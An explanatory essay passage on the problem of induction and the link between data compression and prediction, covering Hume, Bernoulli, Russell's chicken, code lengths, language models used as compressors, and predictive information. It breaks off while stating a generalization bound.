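# Can compressing past data predict the future? Induction and the unstated models behind forecasts

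## What is the dispute, and where did it begin?

Forecasting from data means using a record of what has happened to work out what to expect next. Weather services, insurers and shopkeepers do it, and so do computer programs that learn from examples. Philosophers have argued for about three centuries over what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. More recently, the argument has extended to computer science, where some researchers hold that learning to predict and learning to compress data are the same thing.

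Suppose a shop sold 96, 104, 99, 101, 97 and 103 kettles in the months from January to June. The average of these data is 100, a fact about the past that would stay true whatever happened in July. An owner who expects to sell about 100 kettles in July is making an inference that goes beyond calculating the average.

In statistics, a model is a rule that gives a probability to each possible result, usually with a few adjustable numbers. Probability here means a degree of expectation, from 0 for what one is sure will not happen to 1 for what one is sure will. One model of the kettles is that sales scatter around a fixed level. Fitting the model means setting its adjustable numbers to match the data as closely as possible, which here puts the level at 100. A forecast is what the fitted model gives for a month that nobody has observed yet. Sales also alternated between low and high, starting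 low, so an owner who fits an alternating rule gets a closer match to the table and a July forecast of about 97. The forecasting textbook section *What can be forecast?* describes the skill needed here as telling a random fluctuation from a genuine pattern. Six months of sales are too few to tell which this is, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman later built a riddle on the fact that rival patterns can fit the same data.

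The table also illustrates compression. The owner could write down 100 and then each month's difference from it: −4, +4, −1, +1, −3, +3. This is lossless compression, because anyone could rebuild the table exactly. It saves almost no space over six months but would save a lot over many years, since small differences take less room than full figures. Keeping only the 100 is far shorter, but it is lossy compression because the monthly figures can't be recovered, and like the lossless version it has no entry for July.

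### Bernoulli's urn and Leibniz's diseases

In *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*, Leibniz and Bernoulli were already arguing in 1703 about how to get from past data to a forecast, using deaths as their example. Jakob Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, wanted to know how much likelier a man of twenty is to outlive a man of sixty than to die before him. One can count the ways two dice can make seven, but not the ways a person can die, so Bernoulli proposed counting observed cases. If the young man outlived the old one in 1,000 pairs and died first in 500, Bernoulli would judge the young man twice as likely to outlive the old one as to die first. He had proved that with enough cases the observed ratio will, with as high a probability as you like, come as close as you like to the true one. He illustrated this with an urn holding two white pebbles for every black one, from which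 someone repeatedly draws a pebble, notes its colour and puts it back.

Leibniz answered that new diseases keep arriving, so no number of recorded deaths limits how things may change afterwards. He made the same point geometrically, noting that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of a comet's observed positions.

Bernoulli conceded much in his reply. He wrote that if diseases multiply over time, people must make new observations, and that anyone who used the figures then being collected in London or Paris to determine how long remote ancestors had lived would be badly wrong. This is sensible advice, but new observations correct the table only after the change has happened. The theorem covers an urn whose contents stay the same between draws, and Bernoulli had to add the assumption that a human population is like such an urn. He also granted that the inference about the comet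 would be flimsy unless its true path is a simple curve. He thought it was, because nature everywhere follows the simplest paths. Supporters of compression still rely on a similar assumption.

### Hume's argument

Leibniz had raised a difficulty about diseases, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised it about every conclusion from experience, first in a treatise of 1739 and then more briefly in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). The *Enquiry* repeatedly uses the example of bread. Past experience shows that certain loaves, at certain times, nourished the people who ate them, and everyone expects the next loaf that looks the same to nourish them too. Hume asked what reasoning leads from that experience to that expectation.

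The argument runs as follows, in the order of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* but with kettles for bread:

1. The owner reasons from observed months to an unobserved one. This needs a premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. (The usual name for it is the uniformity of nature.)
2. An argument for that premise must either proceed by pure reasoning, as geometry does, or rest on experience.
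3. Pure reasoning can establish only what it would be a contradiction to deny. There is no contradiction in a July when nobody buys a kettle, or, to use Hume's own cases, in trees that flower in December and snow that burns. So pure reasoning cannot establish the premise.
4. An argument from experience would go: the future has resembled the past up to now, so it will go on doing so. But this is itself a step from observed cases to unobserved ones. It uses the premise it was meant to support.
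5. So there is no argument for the premise, and no chain of reasoning from the six months to July.

Philosophers call inferences of this kind inductive, and the difficulty of finding a basis for them the problem of induction.

Hume thought that habit carries the mind from repeated experience to expectation, in infants and animals as well as adults, and that it serves them well. He did not advise anyone to stop relying on it. He answered the objection that his own conduct refuted his doubts by saying, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. Scholars still disagree about how much he meant to conclude. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim about which mental process produces these beliefs, while most readers have taken him to mean that the beliefs lack justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia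 of Philosophy points out that this stronger conclusion requires the further premise that only a chain of reasoning could justify an inductive inference. Several later replies to Hume dispute that premise rather than any of the five steps.

One response is that the owner claimed only that the July figure was likely, not that it was certain. This exposes a gap in step 3, because being able to imagine the opposite of a conclusion does not rule out a proof, by pure reasoning, that the conclusion is probable. Some philosophers have looked for such a proof. But the response does not address step 4. Bertrand Russell asked only for likelihood in *On Induction*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, and found the same circle. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow may appeal to the laws of motion, but the only evidence that those laws will hold tomorrow is that they have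 held so far. One might also say that we do have experience of the future, since what used to be the future has kept turning out like the past. Russell answered that this is experience only of past futures, while the question is about future ones.

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from the same chapter. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then one day wrings its neck. (Later versions often make the bird a turkey and the day Thanksgiving.) On its last morning, the chicken had more evidence than ever that it would be fed. Russell used the example to distinguish the fact that repetition causes an expectation from the question of whether there is good reason for it.

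Russell's chicken poses a milder problem than Hume's, because no law of nature fails. People who keep chickens commonly eat them, and a better-informed chicken could have predicted its death, which is why Russell remarked that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped. So a pattern can have a perfect record even though it was always going to stop. But the better-informed chicken would be relying on what had happened to other chickens, which raises Hume's question again.

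### Summary or prediction?

People who work with data hold two main views on whether compressing past data can predict the future. In the first, which this report calls the added-assumption view, statistics describes the past, and any forecast comes from an assumption that somebody adds. In the second, which it calls the compression view, learning to predict is finding what makes data compressible, so there is no separate step to add.

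The added-assumption view can draw on the founders of modern statistics. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the purpose of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", which means replacing more figures than anyone can take in with a few quantities. To do this, the statistician imagines an infinite population and treats the data as a random sample from it. On this account, saying that a die has a one-sixth chance of showing a five means that exactly a sixth of an imaginary infinity of throws would be fives, "with the die in its original condition". The statement remains true even if the actual die may wear out. (Probability here is a proportion in the imagined population, not a degree of expectation, but the same point applies to both.) Likewise, the owner's average of 100 kettles describes an imagined endless run of months like the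 first half of this year. It does not show whether July belongs to that run. Fisher thought practical statisticians must frequently ask which population their data are a sample of.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming drew a similar distinction, based on a study's purpose, in his 1975 paper *On Probability As a Basis For Action*. He separated studies that estimate how much of something there is from studies meant to guide action on a process and improve what it will produce. Setting a fair price for the kettles on the shelf calls for a study of what exists. Deciding how many to order for the autumn depends on customers who have not come in yet, so counting the stock more carefully will not help.

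The added assumption can allow for change. Rob Hyndman writes in *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* that forecasters rarely assume nothing will change. They normally assume that things will keep changing in the way they have been, so a business with fluctuating sales will continue to have them. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed level of 100, but it is still an assumption of uniformity in how things change.

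Soon after ChatGPT's release, Chiang (2023) made a popular argument related to the added-assumption view in the *New Yorker*. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* compared a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, with a lossy image file. Chiang described a photocopier that stored one patch for three similar-looking room labels and so printed 14.13 square metres on all three. He argued that a language model likewise keeps an approximation of what people have already written and fills the gaps with plausible inventions. As evidence that such a model had not found the rules behind its text, he cited GPT-3, which got only about ten per cent of sums with five-digit numbers right. That evidence is out of date, since later models do such sums easily. The essay is also not really about forecasting, but Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial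 Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, makes the connection directly and treats Hume's problem as a limit on machine learning when it meets new data.

On the other side, the compression view goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed a general method of prediction that favours short programs. Its best-known advocate is the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who since 2006 has offered a prize for compressing a fixed one-gigabyte portion of Wikipedia without loss. Chiang presents the reasoning behind the prize fairly. Suppose a file holds a million worked examples of arithmetic. An ordinary compression program would shrink it somewhat, but the best way to shrink it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. The calculator would reproduce the million examples and also correctly answer any arithmetic problem that was not in the file.

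The arithmetic example is attractive but a little too easy. Forecasting kettle sales from past sales depends on the uniformity of nature, the assumption that the future will resemble the past, while getting from old sums to new ones does not, because arithmetic cannot change next month. Hume himself put arithmetic among the truths that pure reasoning can establish.

In *Compression Rate Method for Empirical Science and Application to Computer Vision*, the independent researcher Daniel Burfoot (2010) proposed judging scientific theories by turning each into a compression program and seeing how small it makes a large file of measurements, counting the program's own length in the total. No lossless program can shorten every possible file, because any program that shortens some must lengthen others. The common PNG format makes photographs 40 to 50 per cent smaller because neighbouring points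 tend to be alike, but it can't shrink images of random dots. Every compressor therefore relies on a hypothesis about its data, and if the file shrinks, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

A supporter of the added-assumption view could agree with everything so far, but the two views disagree about what the evidence can show. In one of Burfoot's thought experiments, a physicist called Sophie has a large set of results from a unique apparatus, which then explodes and kills the only person able to rebuild it. Sophie cannot test her theory on new results, so she turns it into a compressor, which shrinks the data from 870 billion bits to 3.3 billion. Such compression can't reasonably be called a coincidence, so she has found real structure in the file. But the stated aim is to find the theory most likely to predict a new data set if someone ever rebuilds the machine. That requires the new machine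 to behave like the old one, which nothing in the file can show.

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply to Chiang on the *Computational Complexity* blog, proposes treating everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the model later adds fresh randomness to make new text. This explains better than Chiang's blurry JPEG how a compressed record can yield something that was not in it. It also relies on an imagined population, as Fisher did, which again raises the question of whether next year's writing will come from the same population.

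Some of the disagreement is only about which way the link between compression and prediction runs. The forum post *Compression Moves for Prediction* holds that anyone who wants to predict a system, such as the weather or a language, will end up compressing it somehow. That is hard to deny, but it is a weaker claim than saying that anyone who has compressed a record can predict what comes after it.

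### Three questions that people run together

People dispute whether forecasts from data succeed, what assumption they depend on, and whether anyone can justify that assumption. They often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Forecasts can be tested by writing them down beforehand and counting how many come true. Russell's chicken, which expects the farmer to feed it each day because he always has, would score very well, since it is wrong only on the day he kills it. Russell noted that such failures do not refute induction, because inductive conclusions are only probable. A critic who says that a model merely summarises the past has not yet given a reason to think its forecasts are bad.

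We can work out what a forecast assumes by analysis, often mathematical, without knowing whether the assumption is true. Bernoulli's theorem assumes that the urn stays the same, and the owner's forecast of 100 assumes a steady level of sales.

Hume asked what justifies predicting the future from the past. A good track record does not justify it, because the dispute is about whether we can assume the record will continue. Supporters of compression sometimes pass over this problem. Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, argues that the scientific method rests on unstated assertions about the world and works because they "happen to be true". The success of science is decent evidence only that they have been true so far. Russell thought we must either accept the principle of induction as self-evident or give up on justifying any expectation about the future. He accepted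 it as known independently of experience, but a later paper, *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, argues that this justification fails. Karl Popper rejected both options and denied that science uses induction.

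## In what sense is compressing data the same as predicting it?

Part of the compression view is a theorem with a short proof. Anyone with a rule for assigning probabilities to the next symbol in a sequence can turn it into a lossless compression program, and the more probability the rule gave to the symbols that occurred, the smaller the file. The theorem doesn't establish what we can infer from a small file about the symbols that come next.

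### From probabilities to bits

A bit is a single 0 or 1. Suppose a code gives every possible message its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another, so the reader can tell where each message stops. If one message gets the string 0, no other string may start with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. A two-bit string uses up a quarter of them, and a string of k bits uses up 1/2ᵏ. These shares can't add up to more than 1. The probabilities of all the possible messages also add up to 1, so it makes sense to give each message a share equal to its probability. A message of probability 1/8 then gets a string of three bits. In general, a message of probability p has a code length of −log₂ p bits, which is the number of times you have to halve 1 to reach p. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless code has a shorter average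 length if the messages occur with those probabilities. Information theorists call that average the entropy.

Now let the message be a sequence of symbols x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. Its probability is the probability of the first symbol, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on (the upright bar means "given"):

P(x₁…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

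Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(x₁…xₙ) = −log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The left side is the code length of the whole sequence. Each term on the right is a log loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. The loss is about 0.01 bits if that probability was 0.99, and about 6.6 bits if it was 0.01. So the code length of a sequence exactly equals the total log loss from predicting it one symbol at a time. This holds for every sequence and every prediction rule, even one that predicts badly.

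A symbol with probability 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but an encoder can't write a fraction of a bit. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, solves this by encoding the whole sequence as one number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the message AIXI, in an alphabet of only A, I and X. The model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives A, I and X probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The encoder divides the interval in those proportions and keeps I's part, from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow the interval to between 0.322 and 0.341. Its final width, 0.019, is the product of the four letters' probabilities, which is the probability of the message.

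Any number inside the final stretch identifies the message. To write one down in bits, the encoder starts again from the whole line and keeps halving it, writing 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper, until it has a piece that lies entirely inside the stretch. Here that takes seven halvings and produces 0101010, where the ideal length is 5.7 bits. Such a piece always turns up by the time the pieces are half as wide as the stretch or narrower, which is why the overshoot stays below two bits. That is two bits for the whole file, however long it is, so for a file of any size the overshoot hardly matters. (Rounding inside the computer adds a little more, which is negligible at ordinary precision.)

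The receiver decodes by running the same model. It recovers the first letter by finding which letter's stretch contains the number, then feeds that letter to the model to get probabilities for the second, and so on. According to *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026), when the model is a large language model, both ends must use the same model, the same way of cutting text into pieces, and all the same coding settings. The receiver has only the symbols already decoded, so the sender must also base each probability on the earlier symbols alone.

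### Eight ones in a row

A small example shows what a code length does and does not contain. Take a sequence of ones and zeros, and a predictor that gives the next symbol being a one the probability

(ones seen + 1) / (symbols seen + 2)

Before any symbol arrives this is 1/2. If the first symbol is a one, it rises to 2/3, after another one to 3/4, and so on. (What would have to be true of a sequence for this to be the right rule is a separate matter, and the identity doesn't depend on it.)

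Suppose eight ones arrive in a row. The probability of the whole run is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 8/9. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving 1/9. Encoding the run therefore takes −log₂(1/9), or 3.17 bits, instead of the 8 needed without compression. The first one takes a full bit because there is no earlier data to predict it from, and the eighth takes only 0.17. Other sequences need longer codes as a result. Any sequence of four ones and four zeros takes 9.3 bits under the same rule, which is more than the 8 it would take uncompressed.

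After the eight ones, the rule gives a ninth one a probability of 9/10. A one would add 0.15 bits to the total, while a zero would add 3.32, more than the previous eight symbols put together. Even with the zero, the nine symbols would take 6.49 bits, still fewer than nine. The first eight would still take only 3.17 bits, and anyone with the rule could rebuild them from those bits even if every later symbol were a zero.

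A second predictor agrees with the first for eight symbols, then swaps the probabilities of one and zero from the ninth onwards. Its code length for the eight ones is the same, 3.17 bits, but it gives a ninth one a probability of 1/10. The record provides no basis for choosing between the two, since they made the same forecasts throughout it. One can object that the second rule is contrived and takes longer to describe, and some theories, such as minimum description length and Solomonoff induction, would penalize it for that. But that penalty comes from a preference for short descriptions, not from the code length of the eight ones.

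A code length is therefore a record of how well a series of past forecasts did, and by itself it implies nothing about the next symbol. It is still a rather good record, because each forecast was made before its symbol was seen and could have been wrong. The kettle seller, by contrast, calculated the average of 100 after seeing all six months' figures. A critic who calls a well-compressing model a mere summary of the past overlooks this difference, but can fairly say that a run of successful forecasts is still a fact about the past.

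### Turning a compressor into a predictor

A lossless compressor can also be turned into a predictor. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) states that any lossless compression method implicitly defines a probability model of its data. The common program gzip replaces repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences, without computing probabilities for the next letter. But you can add each possible next letter to the end of a file, compress each version, and halve the probability for each extra bit. If adding an "a" takes two bits and adding a "b" takes three, then "a" is twice as probable as "b". Rescaling these values so that they add up to one gives a probability for each possible next letter.

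This works badly with real compression programs. Ratsaby (2010), in *Prediction by Compression*, generated sequences of bits on which the best possible predictor would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and then predicted each bit by checking which candidate gave the smaller file. The first attempts had a much higher error rate, and several improvements only reduced it to around 40 per cent. Part of the trouble was that the compressor had a minimum file size, so the two candidates often produced files of equal length and the prediction was random. The error began to fall towards 30 per cent only after Ratsaby rewrote the data in a more repetitive form and repeated each candidate about two thousand times.

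Delétang and colleagues tried the same thing with gzip on a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords. The program continued it with jumbled letters, while language models given the same passage produced grammatical sentences about life peers. Delétang and colleagues point out that in theory a good compression rate does not strongly guarantee good continuations. Small errors build up as each predicted symbol becomes part of the record used to predict the next. Also, gzip saves space by reusing long strings, and a search that adds one letter at a time misses those savings. The identity between compression and prediction still holds, since it concerns probabilities for one next symbol at a time, but it can hold for a program with little practical use as a predictor.

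### Language models as compressors

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so it is a predictor in the sense above. Its developers train it to lower its log loss on a large body of text, which, by the identity, means training it to compress that text. The claim that language models learn by compressing is therefore an accurate description of their training, whether or not the conclusions people draw from it are right. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that when such a model drives an arithmetic coder, the size of the compressed text depends almost entirely on how good the model's predictions are.

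Delétang and colleagues measured this in 2023. Their largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on text. They used it to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random data, in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. No method should be able to compress the random data. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Its gzip figures are for each gigabyte compressed as a whole. When gzip compressed the data in 2,048-byte pieces, the figures were 48.1 per cent for text, 68.6 for images and 38.5 for speech.

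| Data | gzip | Chinchilla 70B, model not counted | Chinchilla 70B, model counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia text | 32.3 | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |
| Images | 70.7 | 48.0 | 14,048.0 |
| Speech | 36.4 | 21.0 | 14,021.0 |
| Random data | 100.0 | 100.8 | 14,100.8 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. On either set of figures, a text model compressed images better than PNG (58.5 per cent), a format designed for images, and speech better than FLAC (30.3 per cent), a format designed for sound.

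The Wikipedia figure is the least informative, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The results for images and sound are more informative. The training data contained practically none of either, so the model must have learned the patterns in each piece from the earlier part of that piece. This is decent evidence that a system trained to predict one kind of data can learn to find patterns more generally. But the same experiments included much smaller models trained only on Wikipedia. One of these, with 200,000 parameters, shrank Wikipedia text to 30.9 per cent of its original size but nearly doubled the size of the images. Its forecasts were good for data like its training data and confidently wrong elsewhere, and nobody could have told how it would do on images from its performance on Wikipedia alone.

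The right-hand column counts the size of the model itself, because the receiver can't decode anything without the model. If the model's size didn't count, a sender could hide the whole file inside the "model" and claim perfect compression. At two bytes for each parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the file to be sent takes up one. Counting the model's size changes which model compresses best. Delétang and colleagues found that, among the smaller models, each amount of data had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more bytes than they saved.

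The sender can also avoid transmitting a model's parameters by sending only the training program, which both ends then use to train an untrained model as the data come through. The early symbols take more bits because the model predicts them badly. The counting rule for ones and zeros works like this, which is why its first symbol takes a full bit. Delétang and colleagues did not try this with their large models because of the computation required. Others have since moved in this direction. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, report that the record for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia stood at about 97 megabytes in September 2026, against about 323 for gzip, including the size of the programs. The leading entries use neural networks to make their predictions. At least on this file, the methods that learn to predict best also compress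 best, even when the size of the program is counted.

Hurwitz and colleagues also survey another use of compressors, sorting things into categories. To decide whether a news story is about sport or business, one can add it to a pile of sports stories and to a pile of business stories, compress both piles, and choose the one whose compressed size grew by fewer bytes. In their own tests with full training sets, this method got 90.6 per cent of news stories right, against 92.7 for conventional methods. It did better than conventional methods on malicious software (93.6 per cent against 85.2) but much worse on images of handwritten digits (38.5 against 96.9). It did better on digits in the tests with few examples, but only when the researchers added the images together pixel by pixel, since joining two image files end to end gave the compressor nothing to reuse.

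The survey describes earlier work in which language models gave unpredictable results at classifying text, even though they compress it far better than gzip does. A likely reason is that two unrelated texts joined together don't resemble anything in the training data. Hurwitz and colleagues conclude that the link between better compression and better prediction is sound for theoretically perfect compressors but still needs more evidence for real ones. This is consistent with the identity between compression and prediction because they use "prediction" more broadly. The identity covers only the probability of the next symbol in the sequence being compressed. Whether skill at that carries over to another task has to be tested.

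### Scoring theories by file size

Burfoot proposes using the identity to judge scientific theories. In one of his stories, a self-styled shaman challenges Sophie, the physicist, to predict how long a ball will stay in the air. She calculates 2 seconds, and he writes down "between 1 and 30". The ball lands after 2.134 seconds, and the shaman claims victory because that time falls within his range but doesn't match her figure.

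We can settle the argument with log loss. Sophie's figure is the centre of a range of probable results, which Burfoot represents by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. If we spread the shaman's forecast evenly over his 29 seconds, Sophie's forecast gives about 35 times as much probability as his to results near 2.134 seconds, so recording the measurement takes about 5 fewer bits with hers. Over many throws, her forecasts produce a visibly smaller file.

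If compressed file size alone decides the contest, people have a reason to cheat. After Sophie compresses the dead experimenter's results to 3.3 billion bits, a rival publishes a theory that compresses them to 2.1 billion. But the rival's program is 6.7 billion bits long because it contains many parameters fitted to those same results. Burfoot therefore adds the program's length to the size of the compressed data. This brings the rival's total to 8.8 billion bits, and Sophie stays ahead because her program is tiny. In his full procedure, the competition stays open, and a new theory replaces the champion whenever its total is smaller.

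Burfoot presents this as a graded version of Karl Popper's demand that a scientific theory be open to refutation. A theory can save bits on some results only by giving others a lower probability, so the file may get bigger if those others occur. Popper's test passes or fails a theory, whereas comparing file sizes can rank two imperfect theories. That seems an advantage, since most useful theories are imperfect. Burfoot also expects the best compressors to use concepts that correspond to real things. For example, a program compressing video from a roadside camera could predict most of the next frame from the last one if it identified cars and estimated their speeds.

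The database in this competition is fixed, however, so a theory is scored on old data even though the aim is to predict new data. Burfoot writes that once a theory has been shown to compress a database well, the claim that it describes those data well "is valid for all time". Later researchers may find a better theory or show that the old one does badly on a related database, but they can't undo the result. This is correct, but it means the result can't be a prediction about future observations, because none of them could overturn it.

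Bayesian Investor's *science as compression* (2016), a review of Burfoot's book, holds that Burfoot's method and ordinary testing by prediction mostly give the same results. They should, as long as new data resemble the database. Language models can be used to check how long that resemblance lasts, because each model's training data stop at a cutoff date. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared how well models compressed text from different dates. Two generations of Meta's Llama models did about equally well on text from October 2017 to January 2020. On later text, the older model soon got markedly worse, while the newer one did as well as before until its own cutoff in September 2022 and then also declined sharply. The models probably did worse on later text both because they had already read some of the earlier text and because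 the things people write about had changed. Their similar results on text from before 2020 gave no sign of the later difference between them.

The obvious fix is to score models on text written after their training ended. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) does this by measuring how much models compress newly published writing. The limitations it lists make this hard to keep up. Copies of the text may already be in a model's training data, and newer models may train on the test texts once those are public, so somebody has to keep collecting new ones. Still, this tests prediction in the ordinary sense, and it is closer to Burfoot's aim than his own fixed database is.

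### How much of a record bears on the future?

Even when nothing changes, storing a record and forecasting from it call for different things. In 2001 Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They defined the predictive information of a process as the mutual information between its past and its future. This is a saving in bits. Take the average number of bits needed to store a stretch of the past by itself, add the number needed to store a stretch of the future by itself, and subtract the number needed to store the two as one file:

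predictive information = S(past) + S(future) − S(past and future together)

Here S is the entropy, the average code length under the correct probabilities. If the past and future are independent, the joint file is as long as the two separate files combined, and the predictive information is zero.

A hypothetical machine prints ones and zeros. The first symbol is equally likely to be either, and each later symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. If we know these probabilities, a repeat takes 0.15 bits to encode and a switch takes 3.32, the same as the two possible ninth symbols in the earlier example. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.469 bits. A record of 1,000 symbols takes 1 bit for the first symbol and an average of 0.469 for each of the others, about 470 bits in all, and no lossless method can do better on average.

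A forecaster needs almost none of this, because the machine's next symbol depends only on its last one, and the 999 symbols before that make no difference. Encoding the next symbol takes 1 bit without the record and 0.469 bits if we know the last symbol. The difference, 0.53 bits, is all the information the record contains about the future. This total doesn't grow if we include later symbols, because the past affects them only through the next one. The record's information about individual symbols also shrinks quickly with distance, to less than a hundredth of a bit for the symbol ten places ahead. The other 469 or so bits in the file mostly record where the earlier switches occurred, which we need to rebuild the record but not to forecast.

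This is the plainest case I know of a perfect summary that is nearly all irrelevant to what comes next.

The gap isn't always so wide. If the machine strictly alternated between one and zero, a record of any length would compress to a single bit, the starting symbol, which is also all a forecaster would need. But with any randomness in the process, the compressed record grows in proportion to the original's length, while the predictive information grows more slowly or not at all. Bialek and colleagues show that the predictive information's share of the compressed record then always shrinks towards zero.

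They also show that the compression rate is a poor guide to how much there is to learn. They simulated three chains, each of a billion tiny magnets pointing up or down. In the first, neighbouring magnets influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, the strength changed every 400,000 magnets. In the third, it changed just as often, and the influence also reached beyond immediate neighbours. For all three, the number of bits needed to describe a stretch of the chain grew in a straight line with its length. The differences appeared only after they subtracted that straight line. The remainder, called the predictive information, stayed constant for the first chain, grew slowly for the second and grew faster for the third.

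The slow growth comes from learning. Suppose that we don't know the printing machine's repeat probability and have to estimate it from the record. The error of such an estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so the number of values we can tell apart grows like √N. Picking out one of √N values takes log₂ √N bits, which is ½ log₂ N. If K separate parameters are unknown, the total is

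(K/2) log₂ N

plus an amount that does not grow. For one parameter and 1,000 symbols this comes to about 5 bits, and making the record four times longer adds just one more. A forecaster now has to keep the last symbol and a tally of repeats and switches, which is still tiny beside the 470 bits. The faster growth in the third chain occurs when there is no fixed list of parameters and a longer record keeps bringing weaker patterns into view. Bialek and colleagues see hints that language is like this, which would help to explain why language models go on improving with more text.

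An encoder that has to learn the repeat probability uses slightly more bits per symbol than one that knew it from the start, and the extra bits add up to the same (K/2) log₂ N. So the compression view is right that learning shows up as a fall in code length, but the fall is a small part of the total length, which is what people usually report.

These calculations all assume that the process is stationary, meaning that the same probabilities govern it at every date. Bialek and colleagues make this assumption explicit and note that a model of past observations is useful only because we expect it to remain valid. If the machine starts switching nine times in ten from the 1,001st symbol, the first 1,000 symbols will still fit into 470 bits. But a forecaster who goes on expecting repeats will need about 3 bits for each new symbol, three times as many as if they treated each one as a coin toss.

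### Keeping only what helps prediction

If most of a record is useless for forecasting, one could try to compress it by discarding the useless part. This is a form of lossy compression, and the technique for it is called the information bottleneck. *The information bottleneck method*, the paper that introduced it, listed prediction among its uses. Susanne Still (2014), in *Information Bottleneck Approach to Predictive Inference*, applied it to time series.

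The method replaces each possible past with a summary and measures two things about the summary. Its memory is the number of bits it holds about the past, and its predictive power is the number of bits it holds about the future. In the form that *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* gives, one looks for the summary that makes

memory − β × predictive power

as small as possible. The number β sets how much memory one is willing to spend on a bit of predictive power. At 1 or below, the best summary is an empty one, because no summary of the past can hold more about the future than it holds about the past. As β rises, it becomes worth keeping more.

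For the printing machine with known probabilities, here are four possible summaries:

| Summary | Memory (bits) | Predictive power (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The last symbol, copied wrongly one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| The last symbol | 1 | 0.53 |
| The last two symbols | 1.47 | 0.53 |

Keeping two symbols is wasteful at any β, because the second takes up memory without improving the prediction. The unreliable copy scores better than the exact one when β is 2, and worse when β is 10. When β is very large, the method groups two pasts together exactly when they give the same probabilities for the future. This machine has two such groups, pasts ending in one and pasts ending in zero, and earlier symbols don't affect the grouping.

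This answers the complaint that a model is only a summary. Any model built from data is a summary of past observations, as Still says at the outset, but some summaries are much better for forecasting than others. Being short isn't enough to make a summary useful, since the shortest summary is an empty one. The 470-bit file loses nothing, but it is far bigger than a forecaster needs.

But the calculation requires the joint probabilities of pasts and futures, which Still notes people usually don't know in practice and must estimate from the data. One way is to cut the record at many dates, treat what came before each cut as a past and what came after as a future, and count how often each pairing occurs. With too little data, the counts make the past seem more informative about the future than it is, so Still applies a correction and limits how many groups the method may form. A longer record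 reduces that error, but every "future" in the count has already happened. Russell called these past futures, and the method finds the best summary for predicting them.

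## What has to stay the same for past data to yield a forecast?

A summary of past data helps a forecaster only if something about the process carries over to unseen cases. Statisticians have several standard ways to state what must carry over, and this table lists them roughly from the strongest assumption to the weakest.

| Assumption | What may vary | What may not | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
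| Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) | The values | The distribution they come from | A limit on future errors, given a rule's length and its past errors |
| Exchangeable | Also how much earlier values reveal about later ones | The probability of a record when someone reorders it | A rule for learning from counts, once there is a prior |
| Stationary and ergodic | Also the patterns in the order of the values | The way the past affects what comes next | Forecasts that become as good as possible on average |
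| Slowly drifting | Also the distribution, a little at a time | The limit on how fast it moves | Guarantees that weaken as the change grows |

### Separate draws from one distribution

Observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Draws from Bernoulli's urn meet this condition as long as its contents stay the same. The assumption is strong, but it supports a theorem linking a short description of past data to success on new cases. The identity between compression and prediction does not establish that link by itself.

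Take a rule that sorts emails into junk and other mail. Its observed error is the share of n past emails that it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new draw from the same distribution wrong. Suppose that the rule takes L bits to write down, in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule satisfies

true error ≤ observed error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

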